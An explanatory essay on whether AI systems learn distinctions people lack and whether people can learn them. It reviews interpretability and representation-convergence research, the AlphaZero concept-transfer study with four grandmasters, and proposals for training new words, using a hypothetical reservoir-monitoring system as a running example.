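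The labelling step also makes unfamiliar distinctions hard to notice. Usually, a language model reads texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, then describes what the high ones have in common. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) chooses names for the features of an image model from a large fixed vocabulary. A method like this could only give the reservoir pattern an existing name, perhaps "souring". Researchers can test a label by having a language model apply it to further texts and comparing the results with the feature's values. A label for a machine-only distinction should do badly on this test, but so should a label for a feature that is mostly noise. If a label does reasonably well, researchers may then sort the data by it and ignore the activations, which discards whatever the label failed to capture.

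Like the other methods, autoencoders assume that the system represents patterns as straight directions, so all of them might miss the reservoir pattern if the system represented it in a more complex way.

### Finding an ambiguity without naming it

A method can find an ambiguity without identifying any single feature. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several rival rules at once. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds fit equally well. In a medical case they cite, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead.

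Their network has several outputs, called heads, and each head is a separate rule. Besides the labelled examples, the method needs unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which the system will work, such as pictures that include some cows on sand. Training keeps this total small:

Σ L(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ R(*fᵢ*)

L measures how badly a head fits the labels. MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled inputs, meaning how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. R stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same answer.

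Penalizing mutual information between the two heads pushes them to rely on different features. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled input while relying on the same feature. Suppose cows and camels are equally common on grass and on sand in the unlabelled pictures. Two heads that always agree share one bit of information, and so do two heads that always disagree. A head that classifies the animal and a head that classifies the background share none, because knowing the background doesn't help predict the animal.

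Next, a person labels a few of the unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, where every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the chosen head was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a network chosen in the same way from two trained independently.

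The reservoir would be a difficult case for this method. Rules A and B agree on 92 per cent of new samples. If contaminants are high in half of those samples, the two rules share about 0.66 bits, so the mutual-information penalty would push the network away from this pair and towards rules that disagree more often. But a rare disagreement can still matter a great deal, and an operator would presumably want to know about it.

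Even if training produced heads for both rules, a person would still have to choose between them. The operator would label the disputed samples "clean", as before, and the method would keep rule A. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing by inspection. In one of their tests, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and a heat map showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could pick the right head. A heat map of rule B would highlight all forty readings without showing the operator what the system had found in them.

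### Distinctions that people could not interpret

Some studies have found distinctions that the researchers could not put into words. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks to predict the next frames in videos of moving objects and worked out how few numbers the networks needed to describe the object's state. For a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, the networks needed four. Physicists also need four, the two angles and the speeds at which they change. But the researchers could not match all of the network's variables to these or to other quantities they tried.

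The two angles and their speeds already describe the pendulum's state completely, so the network's variables must be combinations of them rather than new physics. Many different sets of four numbers would describe the state equally well, and nothing in training favors the set in the textbooks. The variables would then be like the weighted sum of forty readings, which the operator could follow but not use. The study also used videos of things like flames and a lava lamp, which have no agreed short list of variables. The network's variables might be more novel there, but they are also harder to check.

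Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give stronger evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and altered each one, too slightly for a person to notice, until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled it with that class, so a picture that looked like a cat might be labelled "truck". To a person, about nine in ten of the new labels are wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. So the alterations must have carried real information about what cats and trucks look like, which a network can learn from although people can't see it. Networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina are probably a similar case.

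These results make it likely that machine-only distinctions exist, at least in images. Premise 1 also requires two readings of a task to differ on such a distinction, and the photographs give less support for that. Suppose the visible animal in an altered picture is a cat, but the invisible features point to a truck. An operator who wants pictures of cats can answer "cat". The query works, as it did with the bright American tank, because the operator cares about what they can see. The reservoir operator, however, wants clean water, and water can be unclean even when they can't see anything wrong with it.

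### Do networks converge on the same distinctions?

A more general argument against premise 1 draws on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a more general system has fewer to choose from. It also argues that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. If people's concepts also approximate this shared model, we might expect machines to end up with distinctions that people would recognise.

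To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues give the same items to two networks and list each item's *k* nearest neighbours according to each network. The score for item *i* is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

*sᵢ* = |Nₐ(*i*) ∩ N_b(*i*)| / *k*

If each list has ten neighbours and three appear on both, the score is 0.3. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also matched image models more closely when the image models were given Wikipedia pictures and the language models were given the captions. In one example, language models trained only on text arranged colours much as human vision does.

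The highest agreement between language and image models was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) think this figure exaggerates the agreement on fine detail, because the original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With so few pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other car. With millions, it may be a car in the same pose for an image model and a caption about the same make for a language model. In one comparison, with *k* = 10, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the collection to 15 million. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within those categories differently. An operator who already knows the broad category needs help with those details.

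*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures rise with the number of activations even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that they no longer correspond between the two networks, repeat the whole comparison many times, and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall layout largely disappears, but each item's neighbours still overlap significantly across networks.

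Recent papers disagree about how far models' representations converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the best match between layers can remove the overall trend, and that the drop Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from holding the number of neighbours fixed while the distances they cover shrink. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models agree strongly on overall layout and less on neighbours, roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard similarity measure, so some of the similarity seems to come from the networks' shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026),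 by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming.

Premise 1 could survive even if the hypothesis were true. An accurate model of reality would presumably contain a lot that people haven't discovered yet. Ten water systems from different companies might all converge on the same pattern without helping any operator understand it. Huh and colleagues also say that two systems with fundamentally different information can't reach the same representation, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. Both limits matter here because the reservoir system has a narrow purpose and forty readings, of which the operator understands a few.

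### Do stronger models become more like people?

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that whether a model's distinctions are new to people depends on how capable the model is. Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* that Olah expects very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat better ones to rely on confused abstractions. He expects abstractions to become crisp and recognisable near human level, then increasingly alien beyond it, as models find better distinctions than people use.

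Image classifiers seem to fit the later part of this conjecture. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that classifiers became better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Classifiers more accurate than that predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 model from a family that outperforms people on a version of the test, predicted them no better than a small model from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object. As classifiers became more accurate, the parts they relied on matched people's choices better at first and then less well. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) also finds that larger image models and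 longer training reduce agreement with human perception.

But a classifier can differ from people without using anything they lack a concept for. According to Linsley and colleagues, the more accurate models had begun to use background textures, overall image statistics and labels in the picture. Some of those statistics may have no name, but anyone can understand a question about a label or a watermark. The trend is also not inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained models to attend to the parts of images that people had marked, the models matched both people and monkey neurons better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) similarly concludes that classifiers can be accurate without giving up this match.

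Language models, by contrast, appear to become more human-like in their representations as they get larger. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) finds that larger models and models trained on more text have more human-like representations, though the correlation with the amount of text is modest (0.33). In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), larger models that handle both images and text start out closer to people's judgements of which things are similar. However, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study in which the apparent advantage of larger models in predicting brain activity shrank or even reversed when language models were compared with untrained networks of the same size and design.

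In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared how twenty people and five language models rated 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, such as space, time and emotion. They then tested how well the ratings explained the match between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. Larger models came closer to people, but clear gaps remained for emotion, social content and whether something is alive. The researchers interpret these as areas that the models capture only partially. If so, the gaps are evidence of distinctions that people have and machines lack, rather than distinctions found only in machines.

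Training probably explains much of the difference between image and language models. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human concepts, while an image classifier is trained to give the right answer however it reaches it. The reservoir system is more like the classifier, since it learned from chemical readings and 200 marks. The language results also don't test the part of Olah's conjecture that matters most here, because GPT-4.1, the most capable model in Hong and colleagues' study, is well behind the current frontier, and a machine could hardly far surpass people at rating words.

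None of these comparisons can show that a model has no machine-only distinctions. They test whether a model treats familiar pictures and words as people do. A model could match people on every item and still use a further distinction that doesn't affect how it treats those items. McGrath and colleagues' probes have a similar limitation. Their chess positions came from an archive of human games, so a distinction that matters only in positions people never reach would be hard to detect.

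Premise 1 is therefore plausible, and Ilyas and colleagues' photographs come close to proving its first half, but these studies don't include a case where a machine-only distinction made an operator's instructions ambiguous. The water company could look for one by taking the samples on which rules A and B disagree and asking its chemists for every named quantity that might separate them from the rest. If one of those quantities did, the system could ask about it. If none did, the company could train new networks from different random starting points to see whether the same pattern came back. A pattern that kept coming back probably wouldn't be a quirk of one network, but it might still be an accident of the 200 samples, since all the networks would have learned from the same marks. To rule that out, the company would need fresh samples and some sign of trouble that doesn't depend on the operator's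 judgement, such as sick fish.

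## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

If the water company's checks suggest that the pattern is real and that no named quantity accounts for it, the operator might have to learn a new concept to answer the system's question. According to premise 2, nobody can give them that concept. A chess experiment tests this premise directly. A team based mainly at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero for ideas that chess players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's strongest players.

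Schut and colleagues cite a Go move as a prominent case of M − H, knowledge that only a machine has. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, and its 37th move in the second game was exceptionally strong and astonished both Lee and the commentators. Someone who had seen only this move could copy it if the same position came up again, but would not know which other positions call for something similar. A teacher would need more positions in which the program's move relies on the same idea.

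In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues described a way to collect such positions in chess. The revised journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), uses the same method but gives the players' results in more detail and draws more cautious conclusions from them.

### Finding the idea behind a choice

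AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who is winning. The search uses these numbers to try out lines, which are sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the line it rates best. Every position along a line has its own activations in the network, so the researchers could compare the line AlphaZero chose with one that the search had explored and rejected.

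They assumed that AlphaZero chose one line over the other because of some concept, and that the chosen line scores higher for that concept at every step. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ those at the same step of the rejected one. The concept vector *v* is then the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t* ≤ *T*

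The researchers require that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. They implement this by keeping the sum ‖*v*‖₁ small, which makes most of the numbers in *v* zero, as in a sparse autoencoder.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and each line were three steps long. The first activation is higher on the chosen line than on the rejected line by 1, then 2, then 1. The second is higher by 3, then lower by 1, then equal. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step. Both (1, 1) and (1, 0) keep the chosen line ahead by at least 1 at every step, and the method would pick (1, 0) because its sum is smaller. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition in the formula as printed and have the smallest sum, so the actual calculation presumably also requires some minimum lead.

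AlphaZero may also choose a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these cases the researchers reversed the inequality. They compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that branched off a move or two later, so that fewer vectors would fit by chance. They ignored rejected lines that the search had rated about as highly as the chosen one, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

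To find complex ideas, the researchers used only the 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games against itself on which the finished version and an earlier one disagreed about the best move. The earlier version was 75 points weaker on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. With that difference, the stronger player is expected to score about 61 per cent.

Schut and colleagues also tested the method on concepts people already have. They derived vectors from labelled positions and checked whether the inequalities held for positions they had set aside. At layer 19, the end of the network's main body, the inequalities held 99 per cent of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92 per cent for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly towards the vector for a strategic theme, the network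 solved more puzzles on that theme. The method can therefore find vectors that correspond to real chess ideas and affect how AlphaZero plays. But without labels it also produces many vectors that represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so the researchers needed a way to discard those.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

They first measured teachability on machines. For each candidate vector, they collected more positions in which the inequalities held, which they call prototypes. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that understood chess but chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes by reducing

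Σ KL(πₜ(*x*), πₛ(*x*))

where πₜ(*x*) and πₛ(*x*) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each move in position *x*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They then counted how often teacher and student chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen.

Any student might improve if a stronger player shows it good moves, so for comparison the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes did better on unseen prototypes. By the end of the short course, they had reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play (the preprint put the upper figure at 100,000). They also did better on random positions than the students trained on such positions. The prototypes therefore seem to have been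 good general chess lessons as well as lessons in one concept.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the choice of student, so it is unclear how many concepts failed because there was no suitable student who didn't already know them, and how many failed because the student didn't learn them.

The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. To check whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from those games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set's activations, which is the number of independent directions the activations cover. In a network with two activations, a set would have rank 1 if its points all lay on one straight line through zero, and rank 2 if they were spread across the plane. At layer 19, the rank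 was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw boards had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730, so the researchers concluded that the difference did not come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

The extra 412 directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't, but the difference may not be a concept. Layer 19 has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, so a new direction might only reflect a familiar arrangement of pieces in an unfamiliar place. Players also understand many positions they would never choose to enter, so a direction missing from their games may still be familiar to them. The comparison only counts directions, so human games might cover some that AlphaZero's games lack.

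The filter itself asks whether a particular vector *v* is easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The researchers extracted *k* basic directions from each set of activations, *u*ᵃ from AlphaZero's games and *u*ʰ from human games, and calculated

min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²

Each half of the formula is the smallest error possible when rebuilding *v* as a sum of multiples of those directions. A positive result means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt *v* more accurately. Concepts had to have a positive result for every *k* tested, which removed a further 27.1 per cent. But all the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so the directions from those games probably had some advantage even for ideas that players know well. Applying the same formula to familiar ideas found in AlphaZero's games would show how large that advantage is.

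### Four grandmasters and their scores

According to the preprint, the four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers wanted players this strong because they expected the new concepts to lie just beyond human knowledge. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Kramnik had also co-authored McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, but the published scores are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which are his.

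The players worked at home in three phases. In phase 1 they had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and write down their reasoning. In phase 2 they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and its main alternatives, but no explanation in words. In phase 3 they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments showed no faulty reasoning.

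The researchers say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Phase 2 repeated the phase 1 puzzles, so this total must include them twice, and each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. A player with twelve puzzles per phase had about ten minutes for each puzzle in the tests and five minutes to study each solution.

| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
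| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. Its final score of 44 per cent for the fourth player is consistent with 7 out of 16. The 2025 article includes the counts in the table but still reports this player's gain as 6 percentage points, although the counts give 9. In both versions, the fourth player solved one more puzzle than before.

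### One concept learned and one not

Schut and colleagues describe a concept that one grandmaster seems to have learned. In a phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone there directly, except that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly less safe.

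That small difference decides a line in which White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces as six together, so they avoid this exchange unless it leads to something immediate, such as checkmate. In AlphaZero's line, White just keeps bringing out pieces. White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6 but has a lost position otherwise.

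Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of White's own king, which players learn not to do. The grandmaster chose a different move there too, and solved none of the four puzzles in phase 1. After studying the solutions, they solved two of the four in phase 3. In one, they attacked a pawn to make a black rook defend it from a passive square, before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, they found a bishop move that both stopped an important pawn advance and improved Black's pieces.

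It is hard to see what these positions have in common. The researchers suggest that the concept combines better placement of one's own pieces, restriction of the opponent's, and the use of small tactical weaknesses, but they concede that the exact connection may not be clear. They also built a graph linking concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, in which this concept had strong links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. However, the graph contains 29 per cent of all possible links, so a link alone means little. From a handful of examples, the grandmaster appears to have learned something that neither they nor the researchers could state precisely. This is encouraging for an operator whose system has found a pattern with no name.

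The other concept concerns playing for space while a pawn behind. In phase 1, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance near White's king, but missed a later queen move in AlphaZero's plan. In phase 3, AlphaZero again made no attempt to regain the lost pawn and advanced a different pawn up the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook is badly placed on the square where it defends the pawn, and White keeps advancing.

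The researchers conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples. But someone who solves the first puzzle and misses the second may have already known the concept and misjudged one position. The main text of the 2025 article omits this case, although it reports that scores fell for two of the 13 concepts.

### How strong is the evidence?

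All four players improved, as expected if the lessons worked, but the numbers are small. Five of the eleven extra puzzles came from the first grandmaster, who had solved none before and so could not do worse. The other three together went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39.

Schut and colleagues also report that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They give a standard error of 0.12, an estimate of how much that average would vary by chance, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because it would be about 0.3 even if the gains were spread as evenly as these results allow. At 0.3, the average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so the gain might well pass the usual test, but by a much smaller margin. A cruder check ignores the size of the gains.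 If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18.

Randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests should prevent one test from being systematically harder, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily be harder by chance. The article says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study and presents this one as a proof of concept.

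Even with a bigger sample, the players may have learned something other than the concepts. The 2025 article warns, as the preprint does not, that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers reply that grandmasters of this strength already look for such moves all the time. This is true, but the players could still have learned a lot about AlphaZero's general style. The researchers themselves say that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material (the total value of the pieces), gives more to space and active pieces, and switches easily from one side of the board to the other. A player who noticed only these tendencies would probably solve more of AlphaZero's puzzles, whatever the concept.

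The machine experiment could separate these explanations because some student networks learned from random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmaster study had no such comparison. Even with four players, it could have tested each one on a concept they hadn't studied as well as those they had. If scores had risen equally for both, the players would have learned about AlphaZero in general. This is a serious possibility, because prototypes of one concept also improved the student networks' play in random positions.

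A chess blogger also questions, in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* on Lichess, whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts at all. Strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. Provoking a pawn to advance is a familiar idea, and according to the preprint it occurs in human play. The grandmaster may simply not have calculated far enough to see that the pawn on h6 would make the queen sacrifice work. Five minutes with AlphaZero's lines might then teach players to look further in such positions without giving them a new concept. But the scores may also miss some of what the players learned, because in phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

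The players also never had to judge whether a concept was present. Every puzzle was a prototype of some concept, so they only had to find a good move. Good results in phase 3 would show that players can use a concept when it applies, but not that they can recognise when it does. A reservoir operator needs to recognise which samples have the pattern and which don't, and the fair test described earlier would use equal numbers of each.

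### When the teacher's answer is not the right one

Phase 3 resembles a simulatability test, since the player has to predict AlphaZero's move. In chess this is usually a reasonable measure of learning, because AlphaZero plays better than any person. But its move isn't always the only good one. The researchers did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, partly because that filter would have removed many strategic puzzles. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a rook move, while a grandmaster suggested other moves that also led to a draw. Schut and colleagues admit that the puzzle was uninformative because it had so many reasonable moves.

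A more interesting disagreement arose in a position that AlphaZero had calculated to be a draw. It played a move that forced the draw at once. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move". Black could have continued without risk, and a human opponent might well have made a mistake, so the grandmaster wanted to keep the chance of winning. AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it rates all drawing moves equally.

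Here, the grandmaster understood AlphaZero's choice but disagreed with it. A player who acted on that judgement in a test would lose marks. From an operator, the same response would be an ideal reply to a query, because it shows that they understand the difference between the two options and know which they prefer. A company that measured its lessons only by agreement with the system could mistake such an operator for one who had failed to learn. It would do better to ask operators separately whether a sample has the pattern and whether it is clean.

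Chess is an unusual case because people and chess programs mostly share a goal, which is to win. A chess concept is a means to that goal, so grandmasters can adopt it as soon as they see that it works. The reservoir operator, however, has to decide whether avoiding the pattern is part of the goal. The study is therefore a test of premise 2, that people cannot learn such concepts, but it provides hardly any evidence about what people would want once they had learned them.

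### Teachable concepts and the ones that arise

The study probably refutes the strong form of premise 2. Scores rose on eight concepts, and it would be surprising if none of these was both new to the player and actually learned. But each concept was tested with at most four puzzles, and the best-described success is a rise from no puzzles solved to two.

The weaker claim, that some concepts are too hard to teach in time, is harder to refute with these results, because the researchers removed concepts that were hard to teach to a machine before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. The results therefore cannot show how people would have coped with those concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidate vectors, 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both filters. Many of the rejected vectors were familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the 98 per cent rejected cannot all be counted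 as unteachable concepts. Removing the hard concepts was sensible for testing whether such teaching is possible. An operator cannot select concepts this way, because the question depends on whichever pattern separates the two readings of the task, and the filter might have removed that pattern.

The learners were also a selected group. Schut and colleagues place them in the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players, and suggest that other people might need a different kind of teaching. Grandmasters have learned from puzzles for much of their lives, and they already have most of the ideas that a new one might build on. Their whole course took five hours, whereas children need a year and a half or more to learn how counting works. A reservoir operator with a week to decide has time for a similar course, but may understand far less about chemical readings than Kramnik does about chess.

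The water company could use the teachability filter to identify patterns that an operator might struggle to learn. It could train an earlier version of its system on a few dozen samples with a pattern and see whether that version learned to recognise the pattern in other samples. If it didn't, the operator would probably struggle too. Success would be weaker evidence that the operator could learn the pattern, because the student would have the same design as its teacher and could make thousands of tiny adjustments that no person could follow. The chess preprint similarly notes that teaching another AI system may be inherently different from teaching people.

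The lessons could also be improved. The researchers suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves to see how AlphaZero replies. An operator could similarly change one reading in a sample and watch the system's score. This might expose some of the shortcuts that fixed examples don't correct, such as relying on cloudiness.

### Learning from machines without extracting anything

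Go players seem to have learned from machines without anyone searching a network for concepts. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Moves that nobody had recorded before in the same situation also became more common, and were more often associated with good play than before.

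This evidence covers far more people and games than the chess study and measures play in real competition, but it cannot show what the players learned. Some may have acquired new concepts from the programs' games. Others may have memorised good opening moves or become more willing to try things their teachers had discouraged. Better training methods could also have contributed. The improvement makes it more plausible that people can learn from machines that play better than they do, but it doesn't show that the players gained any specific new concept.

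Chess players have also studied programs for years. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay about scientific results that people may not be able to understand, credits chess programs with making today's top grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation. It adds that the best programs often play in ways that people cannot fully follow. Before the grandmaster study, players had studied AlphaZero's games by hand and picked out habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that people who study games this way look at them through ideas they already have, and so may miss whatever doesn't fit.

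Learning by exposure also suits a Go professional better than an operator. A professional can spend years on it and benefits from whatever they pick up. An operator has to answer a question about one pattern, and becoming a better judge of water in general would help little if they still didn't understand that pattern. Extraction is useful because it lets a teacher choose examples of the distinction in doubt.

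### From chess puzzles to science

In late 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, in which Been Kim, one of the study's authors, discussed the study's wider use. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim has turned her interpretability work towards passing at least some of a network's knowledge on to people. The excerpt describes the grandmasters' comments as a sign of some explicit understanding, but notes that it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

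Kim also accepts that the method may not carry over easily to science. According to a Russian summary of the excerpt on 72news.ru, she grants that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart there and that a scientist is unlikely to be satisfied with solving problems by a method they can't explain to colleagues. She sees no guarantee that researchers will benefit from complex scientific networks, but considers it very urgent to try.

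Puzzles would be easier to make for the reservoir than for most of science, because the system can score any sample and so provide the answers. Kim's other reservation applies fully, since an operator might learn to recognise the pattern from examples, as the grandmaster learned to find AlphaZero's moves, and still be unable to tell the company's managers what they had decided to keep out of the water. In the same excerpt, the physicist Mario Krenn warns of a "dystopia of future science" in which computers produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. For the operator, such a tool would have to turn a pattern across forty readings into something one person can explain to another.

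## Putting the distinction into words

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts without names or explanations. An operator with a week to decide would probably prefer a sentence that describes the pattern. If a system could produce one, the query might not need a lesson, and premise 2 would matter much less. But the sentence would have to use words the operator knows, and people developed those words for their own distinctions.

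### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that to understand or control a machine, people need neologisms, or new words, both for its concepts and for the human concepts they want it to follow. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Existing words stand for human concepts, so applying one to a machine's concept is likely to misdescribe it.

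The opening assumption is close to premise 1, and the evidence for it is mixed, since larger language models seem to represent familiar things more like people do. Hewitt and colleagues expect the differences between human and machine concepts to grow as machines outperform people. They also think that concepts people and machines seem to share would usually turn out to differ when examined closely. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The label makes it easy to assume that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new label, such as *sentiment* with a subscript M for "machine", would remind people that the human and machine concepts probably differ in ways nobody has yet worked out.

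A new word also has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would be too specific, while a word like "thing" is too general. A word for the reservoir pattern would probably meet both requirements, because the pattern appears in at least 8 per cent of samples.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but argue for new words because such descriptions are cumbersome. People who had no word for a house would have to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason for researchers to name a concept they will discuss for years. It matters less to a water company that has to ask one question once, because the question can be long. The company's more serious problem is that a complete description, such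 as a weighted sum of forty readings, may be no use to the operator.

Another objection is that learning a word does not give someone the concept. Two-year-olds, for example, can recite the number words before they understand them. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that while a neologism gives people a short way to refer to a concept, they still have to learn what it means, and can only do so if the concept is just beyond what they already understand. Even so, a word can help before its meaning is learned, as the memorised number words do in Carey's account of counting. A name for the reservoir pattern might be a similar placeholder for an operator, as long as a lesson followed.

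### Training a word

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to make such words. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers add one new token *w* to the vocabulary and give it an embedding *E*. They freeze the rest of the model, so that training can change only the numbers in *E*. Then they collect prompts *x* that contain the new word, each with a wanted answer *y*⁺ and an unwanted one *y*⁻, and adjust *E* to minimise the average of

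L(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

L is small when the model gives the wanted answer a high probability and the unwanted one a low probability. Suppose every prompt ends with "Give me a *w* answer", the wanted answers are one sentence long, and the unwanted ones are the model's usual long replies. Training then moves *E* towards a value that makes the frozen model answer in one sentence. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

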